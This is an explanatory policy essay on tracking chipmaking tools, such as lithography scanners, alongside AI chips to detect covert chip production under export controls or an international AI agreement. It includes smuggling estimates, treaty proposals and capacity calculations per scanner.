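# Tracking chipmaking tools as well as AI chips to detect covert production

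## How AI chips are made, and what tracking them cannot show

An AI chip is a finished data-centre processor for training or running AI models, together with its memory and package. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading ones and pays other firms, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers have also worked out how states might verify an international agreement to limit AI development. Enforcing the export restrictions and verifying such an agreement both require knowing where the chips are. One proposal that would serve both purposes is a chip register, which would record each chip's identity, owner and location.

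A chip enters such a register only if its maker reports it or an inspector watches the factory make it. A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, could make AI chips for years without either happening if its owner kept the fab or part of its output secret. No list would include the chips' serial numbers, and no location check would query the chips. One possible remedy is to also track chipmaking tools, the machines that make, inspect or package chips. Many of these tools are large and very expensive, and for some steps only one or a handful of companies can supply them.

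### From wafer to server

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of one circuit on the wafer, and each copy is called a die once cut from it. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Chipmaking tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

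Most of the steps in making a chip belong to a loop that the fab repeats dozens of times. A deposition tool lays a thin film, such as metal or insulator, over the whole wafer, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive layer called resist on top. A lithography tool called a scanner then projects one layer of the circuit onto the wafer with light, using a master pattern called a mask. The scanner exposes one rectangle at a time, each about the size of one large die, until it has covered the wafer. A wafer pass is one such exposure of a whole wafer. A developer washes away the resist that the light has altered, and an etching tool, usually using plasma, cuts into the film wherever the resist is gone. Other machines strip the leftover resist, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat for the next film. Inspection and measuring tools look for defects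 and check that each new layer lines up with the one below. A wafer for an advanced chip typically spends around three months in the fab.

How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light. The usual formula gives the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ reflects the quality of the rest of the process. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion scanner uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so its resolution limit is about 36 nanometres. An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Standard models have an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. Real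 machines come close to these limits but don't quite reach them.

The densest wiring on "7-nanometre" chips has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nanometres. (The generation names long ago stopped matching any length on the chip.) An EUV scanner can print such a layer in one exposure, but a fab that has only immersion scanners must use multi-patterning, which splits the layer into several patterning steps. In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line, etches, applies fresh resist and prints the lines in between. Another version needs fewer exposures. The scanner prints a sparse set of lines, a deposition tool coats their sides, and an etcher removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the process produces four walls for each original line. Further exposures then cut the lines to length.

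Multi-patterning lets a fab do without EUV scanners, so immersion scanners matter a great deal to any estimate of covert production. But it also reduces the fab's output. The extra exposures take up scanner passes that could have gone to other wafers, and the additional rounds of deposition and etching tie up those tools too. The share of good dice also tends to drop, because a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin a die. IAPS reports that older machines and less efficient processes in China do produce some AI chips, but fewer of them and of lower quality.

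Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. The light is hard to produce and requires firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. It is also hard to steer because air and glass absorb it, so it must be directed entirely by mirrors in a vacuum. Bringing the technology to market took ASML 17 years and €6 billion of research. In 2019, the Dutch government blocked sales of these machines to China at the urging of the United States.

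A processor die must be tested, combined with memory and packaged before it becomes an AI chip. Test equipment probes the dice electrically to find the defective ones. The working dice need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Memory makers produce HBM dice in their own fabs, by much the same process. They then etch vertical holes through the dice, fill the holes with metal, grind the dice thin and bond eight, twelve or more of them into a stack. A packaging plant places the processor and several stacks close together, commonly on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Server makers build the packages into machines for data centres. A covert producer would have to do all of this, or else get the memory and packaging from a supplier who would keep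 the secret.

### Tracking a finished chip

Serial numbers and sales records are the oldest means of tracking chips. Companies used to have employees watch a production run at the fab, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This was expensive and open to abuse. Sales records also become less complete soon after the first sale. A researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Each transaction is an opportunity to divert it. Diversion here means moving a chip, a tool or a tool's output from its declared place or use to an undeclared one.

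The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. Reuters uncovered this tactic, and Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounted it.

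An inspection is most useful when the inspector can compare the count with an expected total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may or may not have gone to China, but without the import total there would have been no discrepancy to investigate.

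Location checks based on signal delay would replace some of these visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond must come from a device at most 150 kilometres away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for such checks, judged them less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and recommended combining them with a central chip registry.

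Critics doubt that timing a chip's replies to a server can verify its location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, relays the objection that proxies and artificial delays would fool the system, especially where a state controls the network. This seems overstated if the check only tests whether a chip is within a certain distance of a server, because added delay makes a chip look farther away, and a cheat cannot remove delay. A more serious attack would be to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. Critics also make the stronger point that data centres leave some chips switched off and isolate others from the internet, so a chip's failure to respond does not prove that it was diverted.

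*Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET study that Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in October 2026, is the most systematic comparison of these methods so far. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, and judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. The researchers still want inspections as a supplement, particularly to follow up suspicious results, and they think it is impossible to know how much smuggling location checks would deter.

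The checks look cheap in absolute terms. CSIS puts the firmware at under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers at $2.5–12.5 million a year, before the cost of compliance staff and audits. CSET's figure for accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and a chip's location does not show who is renting it. Still, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, but Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to start.

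### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make such measures compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton's original version, introduced in May 2025, set a 180-day deadline for location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among mechanisms that include "periodic on-site audits" and signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims legal expertise but makes the good point that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand.

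The feasibility of tracking is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives said otherwise in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

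On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and a separate measure on chipmaking tools. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, identifies the Chip Security Act as one of the three chip bills in the package. The package was not yet law when the text was released, but the House could vote on it within days.

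The committee's version applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and requires them to carry, or be subject to, a security mechanism. This is a sensible way to target smuggling, but a fab secretly making its own chips has no reason to install the mechanism.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling estimates are given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

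Epoch estimated this in two ways. On the export side, it added up the allegations in indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for more than four-fifths of that. Epoch then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected diversion. Its median guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

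On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each might sell in a year, then added a share for buyers who don't use middlemen. Reporters have found dozens of vendors, each of which might sell anywhere from a couple of hundred to many thousands of chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 and an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The headline estimate combines the results from both sides but gives more weight to the export side, where at least some quantities come from court documents.

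Other analysts reached similar estimates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its vendor model from CNAS. Tavenner's cited figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 counts chips rather than computing power, and is very close to Epoch's own count of 466,000 chips for that period.

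### Smuggling and covert production

Every chip in these estimates was made openly by a known fab, usually for a known designer, and a seller invoiced somebody for it. Smuggling starts afterwards, with a shell company or a false destination. A complete chip register with reliable location checks could in principle expose most of it, since each chip would be on the register and would eventually fail a location check.

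Covertly produced chips do not appear in any record. There is no import total to compare with a count on site, and no chip will fail a check, because nobody knows which chips to check. The methods behind the smuggling estimates would not help much either, because they rely on exporters' sales, prosecutions, and vendors who have to make themselves visible to find customers. A state that made chips for its own laboratories could avoid all three.

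Some cases fall in between. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC made those chips in declared fabs with declared tools, and only the customer's identity was false. A register based on TSMC's production records would have listed every chip, but under the wrong customer's name. Preventing this requires scrutinising customers, and US rules of November 2026 again restrict Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

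### Two settings

Who would be hiding production, and from whom, depends on the policy. Under supplier-state export controls, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan decide which tools and chips may go to China, without China's agreement. A Chinese firm that acquires a restricted tool, or uses a permitted one to make AI chips, would be hiding this from BIS and its allied counterparts, quite possibly with its own government's knowledge. IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get around controls on buyers and gain access to immersion scanners. BIS needs permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect anything in China.

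"Covert" production can therefore include undeclared production at a known site. A Chinese fab has no duty to declare its chips to Washington, so its AI chips are undeclared even when analysts know exactly where the fab is. Supplier states want to learn how much the fab can make and which tools it depends on. The quantities look small for now, since IAPS expects China's domestic output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of what US companies produce.

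Under an international agreement, the states that might cheat have accepted the limits and promised to declare their chips and admit inspectors. Any party could be the violator, including the United States. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the American and Chinese governments each verifying the other's compliance, and assume that a violator would be a state with ample resources. Inspectors would have far better access than BIS has in China today, but they would also face a more capable opponent. A state with secret services and closed military sites might hide an entire fab or under-report a declared fab's output.

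Scher and Thiergart propose first locating AI chips, either through self-reports backed by inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then keeping them under watch with cameras or mechanisms on the chips themselves. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor. Covert production would undermine the initial count, because a state can leave chips out of its report and monitors can watch only the fabs they know about.

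## What a register of tools adds to a register of chips

One way to repair the initial count is to require states to declare their chipmaking machines as well as their chips. A 2023 report on lessons for AI treaties from the history of nuclear arms control sketched how this might work. Each state would give an international body the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each of its AI chips and each machine it has for making them. The list of machines would be a tool register. The report did not recommend the scheme. It was meant to show that governments could keep reliable accounts of AI chips mainly with methods they already use for nuclear weapons and materials.

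The argument for declaring chipmaking machines is that a state cannot be making AI chips in secret if it has truthfully reported every site that holds such machines, every machine at those sites and everything the machines produce. A state that does make AI chips in secret must have lied about its sites, its machines or their output, and inspectors would need different evidence to catch each lie.

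### Three ways to make chips in secret

A fab could declare all of its tools and then report fewer AI chips than it makes. The chip register would show nothing wrong, because the fab itself supplies the entries. With a tool register, inspectors can compare those entries with an independent limit, the number of wafers the known machines can process in a year. The tool register doesn't show how many hours the machines ran or which chips they made, and a scanner that prints phone processors can also print AI processors. To track actual use, inspectors would need instruments on the machines, records of the materials the fab buys, or checks at its exits.

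Alternatively, the owner of a declared fab could install machines that it leaves off the list, perhaps in a closed-off part of the building. The chips they make would again be missing from the chip register. With a tool register, an inspector can check serial numbers in the fab, and any scanner that is not on the list is a violation regardless of what it makes. The inspector can also ask the manufacturer how many scanners it delivered. Without a tool register, the inspector would have no list to check an extra scanner against. Neither register helps detect a tool that the state built itself, or acquired before anyone kept records, if inspectors never enter the room where it stands. The 2023 report therefore added checks of the building against its declared design, to find secret rooms, and monitoring of machines and components brought in.

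A state could also build a fab without declaring it. Neither register would list the site, so inspectors would have no reason to visit. They could still detect missing tools by comparing delivery records with the machines they can find. If a supplier has shipped 30 scanners to a country and inspectors can find only 28, they know that two are missing and which models they are, but not where they are. This works only for machines with a delivery record, so it would miss tools that the state built itself or old ones that changed hands before the register existed. Finding a fab equipped with those tools would depend on intelligence, satellite images and the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

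All of this assumes an agreement under which states make declarations and admit inspectors. Under export controls alone, supplier governments can list the tools their companies have sold and use that list to estimate how many chips China could make, but they cannot check it against the machines in Chinese factories.

### Comparing capacity with output

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest two simple ways for inspectors to put an upper limit on a fab's output: measure its floor area or count its lithography machines. If scanners are the bottleneck, the second method amounts to this:

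maximum chips per year = scanners × wafers per scanner per year × good dice per wafer

A hypothetical fab has five declared scanners. Each can do the lithography for 20,000 finished wafers a year, and each wafer yields 30 good AI processor dice. The fab can therefore make up to 5 × 20,000 × 30 = 3 million AI chips a year if it makes nothing else and can get enough memory and packaging. The calculation for real scanners is more involved and comes in the next section. The table compares four things the fab might be doing.

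| What the fab does | Maximum from declared scanners | Chips made | Chips registered | Gap inspectors see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at full capacity and reports everything | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | none |
| Leaves a fifth of its capacity idle and reports everything | 3.0 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |
| Runs at full capacity and hides a fifth of its chips | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 2.4 million | 0.6 million |
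| Hides a sixth scanner and all the chips made with it | 3.0 million | 3.6 million | 3.0 million | none |

An inspector with only a chip register would see 2.4 million chips from the fab that hides a fifth of its output, and would have no reason to expect more. A tool register would show that the fab could have made 600,000 more, and the owner would have to explain the gap. But an honest fab with idle scanners would show the same gap. Its owner might point to maintenance, weak demand or a large order for phone chips, and any of these could be true. A state that planned to cheat would therefore have a reason to buy more tools than it needed and run them below capacity for a few years, until inspectors were used to the gap.

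The owner could also lie about yield. If the fab claims 24 good dies per wafer when it gets 30, the calculated maximum drops to 2.4 million and the discrepancy disappears. To detect this, inspectors would have to test some wafers themselves or see the fab's test data.

Comparing declared output with the declared maximum would not reveal the hidden sixth scanner, because both its capacity and its chips are missing from the declarations. Comparing these totals can detect under-reported output from declared machines. To find undeclared machines, inspectors have to compare the register with the factory floor and with the supplier's deliveries.

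Even for detecting under-reporting, the comparison is rather coarse. If inspectors knew the fab's true capacity only to within 5 percent, 150,000 chips a year would fall inside the margin of error. How much this matters depends on what an agreement prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would make states declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would need about a week. A capacity check could expose the diversion of a large share of a fab's output but would miss a smaller one that was still enough for a serious violation of a treaty this strict.

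### How other proposals treat chip production

Most work on verifying AI agreements pays more attention to chips than to the machines that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking chips from production. Only three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of the categories is a register of tools. The counts depend somewhat on how the measures were sorted. For example, Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report is not counted as including equipment controls, although it recommends them to reduce the number of countries that monitors have to cover.

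Wasil and colleagues treat fab inspections as one of ten verification methods. They argue that inspectors who found EUV scanners at a site could easily tell what kinds of chip it could make. This is right, but the absence of EUV scanners would be less informative, because a fab can make 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners and multi-patterning. They also note that a state could defeat inspections by concealing manufacturing capacity, and could escape customs checks on imported chips by making its own. Both weaknesses are reasons to track chipmaking tools, although Wasil and colleagues don't propose a register of them.

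Scher and Thiergart go further towards tool tracking. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and suggest registering key production sites, recording who holds components along the supply chain, and inspecting fabs to verify their declared capacity. They think that tracking critical components such as EUV scanners would probably make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. This is the most optimistic claim about tool tracking in these proposals, and it depends on cheats having no good alternative to the tracked machines. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this, and worry in particular that highly capable AI could help a state find new ways to make advanced chips outside the monitored supply chain.

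*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. It divides verification into checking that declared uses of chips are compliant and that there are no undeclared uses. Covertly made chips would come under the second task, which includes ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Its proposed checks for this rely partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper mentions rules on manufacturing AI hardware only as a costly option for slowing the growth of computing power if the world needs more time to prepare defences.

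According to the same paper, a sensible cheat will choose the violation least likely to be discovered, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Tracking tools therefore strengthens the whole system if covert production is the easiest violation to hide. If it is easier to hide chips that already exist, inspectors should spend their money on finding those first.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on verifying what computations chips perform inside data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say it covers both fab inspections and production tracking. The report makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state would not need one large, conspicuous building for its secret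 chips, which makes it more important to prevent their production.

### Why the MIRI draft restricts tools more tightly than chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. It is written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Under Article VI, the treaty's technical body would monitor chip production from the making of processor and memory dice at a fab, through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips were installed in a declared data centre. Any facility it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The technical body would also oversee the closure of a monitored fab or its conversion to other products.

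Sales of AI chips between member states of the agreement would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the tools for making them would not. An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would have to approve each tool sale by consensus, weighing the risk that the buyer might divert the tools or withdraw from the agreement. For buyers outside the agreement, the presumption would be to refuse both chips and tools.

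Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas the capacity to make them can supply new ones for many years. They particularly fear that a country might join the agreement, build up an AI chip supply chain with the other members' help, and then leave. Suppose a country buys 100,000 AI chips and withdraws. Five years later, most of them will be obsolete or broken. If it had instead bought the tools to make 100,000 chips a year and kept them running, it would have made half a million by then. The difference is smaller if the tools soon fail without spare parts and service from their makers, but it is still a reason for caution about tools, particularly in an agreement meant to last for decades if necessary.

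A related provision would let the Executive Council cap the total number of AI chips made each year. Members could replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but could not build up a stockpile or manufacturing capacity large enough to let them race ahead after withdrawing. A tool register would be useful even if every member reported its chips honestly, because it would show how fast each could increase production if it left.

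Governments have controlled equipment as well as finished products before. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept restrictions on supplying equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing fissionable material. During the Cold War, the Western allies jointly restricted exports of semiconductor technology to the Communist bloc. The nuclear model is an awkward fit for chipmaking tools, however, because hardly any of them are designed especially for AI chips.

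This makes the definitions in Article VI matter a great deal. Another paragraph leaves members free to trade tools for making advanced chips that are not AI chips, but a fab that bought scanners for phone processors could later use them for AI processors. If the agreement classified tools by the buyer's stated purpose, much of the restriction would be easy to avoid. It would have to classify them by what they can make, which would bring a large part of the ordinary chip industry under the Council's control. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex that nobody has written yet. It suggests starting with memory and processor fabrication, the later assembly steps, and key inputs such as EUV scanners, and concedes that China already has an emerging supply chain of its own.

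### Whether chip tracking and intelligence would be enough

Koopmanschap and Barten give a good reason to doubt that covert fabs should be a priority. They think a secret fab for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for the coming years. As algorithms improve, a violation will require fewer chips, and a smaller, cruder fab might be enough. But the data centre housing those chips would be even smaller than the fab. On their account, hidden data centres will therefore become undetectable sooner than hidden fabs.

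A state that wanted secret computing power at the start of an agreement could leave some of its existing chips undeclared, which would be much easier than building a fab. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company that owned them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and its survey of large facilities had located only 15 percent of the total.

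This argument is strongest against an undeclared fab. It is weaker against a declared fab that under-reports its output or hides a few extra tools, because the building, workforce and power supply all have an innocent explanation. It also applies mostly to the first years of an agreement. Chips that a state hides at the start will age, and the state cannot replace them without a covert source. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new chips are monitored, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement begins. They conclude that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on fabs as violations come to require less computing power.

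Intelligence agencies might find covert production without a tool register, and nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on such agencies. The 2023 report identified four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The IAEA's routine authority was not the main cause in any of the four. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the inspectors had exceptional powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

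By contrast, the report found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. This suggests that careful accounting at declared sites deters cheating there, though the record would look the same if some diversions had gone undetected. States that cheated mostly did so elsewhere, where intelligence agencies had to detect it. A tool register could help detect cheating both at declared sites and elsewhere. Inspectors would use it for accounting at declared fabs, and intelligence agencies, which already watch supply chains, would use it to learn which machines had gone missing.

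The United States and China could each gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed, even if both thought it was dangerous. Some people still doubt that a major power would cheat. They argue that two countries frightened enough of AI to accept such an agreement wouldn't want secret projects, and that each would expect the other's spies to find one. But if both countries could be relied on to resist the temptation, the agreement would need little verification of either chips or tools.

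In the export-control setting, chip tracking is a much poorer substitute for tool tracking, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies make in China. Intelligence and press reports may reveal that a Chinese fab exists without revealing how much it can produce. To estimate its capacity, supplier governments need to know which tools it has.

### Ending production instead

As a fallback, Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest that the agreement could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring fabs and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of new chips for permitted uses. Existing chips could continue to run under supervision. They acknowledge that inspectors would still have to check that fabs had shut down or were making only other kinds of chip.

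A production ban would simplify the chip register, because any newly made AI chip would be a violation and there would be no quantities to dispute. It would also make the tools harder to monitor. The hypothetical fab with five scanners could keep all of them and switch to phone processors, leaving its capacity of 3 million AI chips a year available for cheating or for a quick return to production after withdrawal. Inspectors would need to know both where the tools were and what they were printing. Scher and colleagues think that AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory, but inspectors would have to see the chips to check for these features.

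*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, proposes to remove AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand over unaccounted-for chips. Countries would check one another's compliance, and might monitor people who had worked in the industry in case they secretly started up again. The post argues that the plan will become less effective over time because advanced chipmaking technology is spreading and the number of chips is growing.

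Dismantling existing chips and the supply chain is attractive mainly because it would delay anyone who changed their mind. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They still prefer to let chips and fabs continue under monitoring, because this preserves the use of existing AI and seems to them politically easier.

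Dismantling chipmaking tools would require a complete register first, because governments can't confirm that they have destroyed every relevant machine unless they know how many there were. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of each tool. Otherwise, its owner could report it as scrap and then sell it or strip it for parts. Any tool that inspectors missed would become more valuable, since its owner's rivals would have given up theirs. Afterwards, governments would have to monitor the toolmakers to ensure that they did not build replacements.

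How much monitoring would have to continue depends on whether TSMC would close entirely or keep making chips for phones and laptops, a question a reader raised in reply to *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. The post doesn't settle this, but it suggests that consumers would lose little except AI if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware. A decade ago, fabs made the most advanced chips with immersion scanners. If governments let consumer-chip fabs keep those scanners, they would have to continue tracking the machines, because a fab with enough of them could return to making AI chips by multi-patterning.

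## How many AI chips a few hidden tools could make

A fab would need very few immersion scanners to do this. One scanner can print enough processor dice for several hundred thousand AI chips a year, which is probably far more than a covert producer could finish. The estimate comes from a fuller version of the formula for the hypothetical fab with five scanners:

AI chips per year = (scanners × wafer passes per hour × hours × share of time in use ÷ passes per finished wafer) × dice per wafer × yield ÷ dice per AI chip

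The part in brackets gives the number of finished wafers. Wafer passes per hour is the scanner's rated speed, and a year has 8,760 hours. The share of time in use allows for repairs, mask changes and waiting for wafers. Passes per finished wafer is the number of times each wafer goes through an immersion scanner. The other terms, which convert wafers into AI chips, are the number of whole dice that fit on a wafer, the fraction of those dice that work (the yield), and the number of processor dice in each AI chip.

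### Values for a 7-nanometre chip

For example, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can produce the dice for Huawei's Ascend 910C without any EUV scanners. The 910C was Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025.

*EUV Lithography System* (2015), a trade notice, gives a rated speed of 275 wafers an hour for ASML's NXT:1980Di immersion scanner, and ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives 330 for the newer version. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists uptime above 97 percent, but a machine can be available without working at full speed. ASML reports a record of 4,600 wafers in a day, or about 190 an hour, for a similar scanner, the NXT:2000i. A reasonable figure for an ordinary day is 3,300, half of what a scanner rated at 275 an hour would process running nonstop at that speed. That comes to 1.2 million wafer passes a year.

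The number of passes per finished wafer is the least certain term. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), puts a modern 7-nanometre chip at more than 80 lithography steps. Many of these print coarse layers, which a fab can do with older, cheaper scanners. About a dozen layers are so fine that an immersion scanner has to print each one two to four times, which makes 24 to 48 passes. Some of the other layers need immersion too, so 50 is a plausible central value. At 50 passes per wafer, one immersion scanner can handle about 24,000 wafers a year.

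Each processor die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI. The usual approximation for the number of whole dice on a round wafer is:

dice per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by A, and the second subtracts the incomplete dice around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 dice of this size.

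Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. If a single defect ruins a die, then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis put it near 0.14 for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, about double the figure for comparable TSMC processes. This implies 39 percent of the 910C's dice work. The usable share may be higher, since designers often include spare circuits so they can still sell a die with a small flaw.

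Each 910C contains two of these dice, so one scanner could print enough for about 380,000 AI chips a year. Printing the dice for 100,000 chips would take about a quarter of the scanner's time that year.

| | Immersion, central | Immersion, pessimistic | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated passes per hour | 275 | 275 | 170 |
| Share of time in use | 50% | 25% | 49% |
| Passes per finished wafer | 50 | 116 | 12 |
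| Finished wafers per year | 24,000 | 5,200 | 61,000 |
| Dice per wafer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 39% | 20% | 63% |
| Dice per AI chip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI chips per scanner per year | 380,000 | 42,000 | 1.5 million |

In the pessimistic case, the scanner runs at a quarter of its rated speed. The fab uses immersion for all 80 steps and prints the dozen finest layers four times each, for a total of 116 passes. The yield is 20 percent, the low figure AEI cites for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Even under this harsh combination of assumptions, one scanner could print enough dice for 42,000 AI chips a year. A covert producer who wanted 100,000 would need two or three scanners.

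### The same chip with EUV

An EUV scanner can print each of the dozen finest layers in one pass. In 2019 ASML rated its latest model at 170 wafers an hour and demonstrated just over 2,000 a day under a memory maker's working conditions, about 49 percent of the rated speed. At that daily rate and 12 passes per wafer, one scanner could process 61,000 wafers a year. If the fab also had half SMIC's defect density, 63 percent of the dice would work, and the scanner could support 1.5 million AI chips a year.

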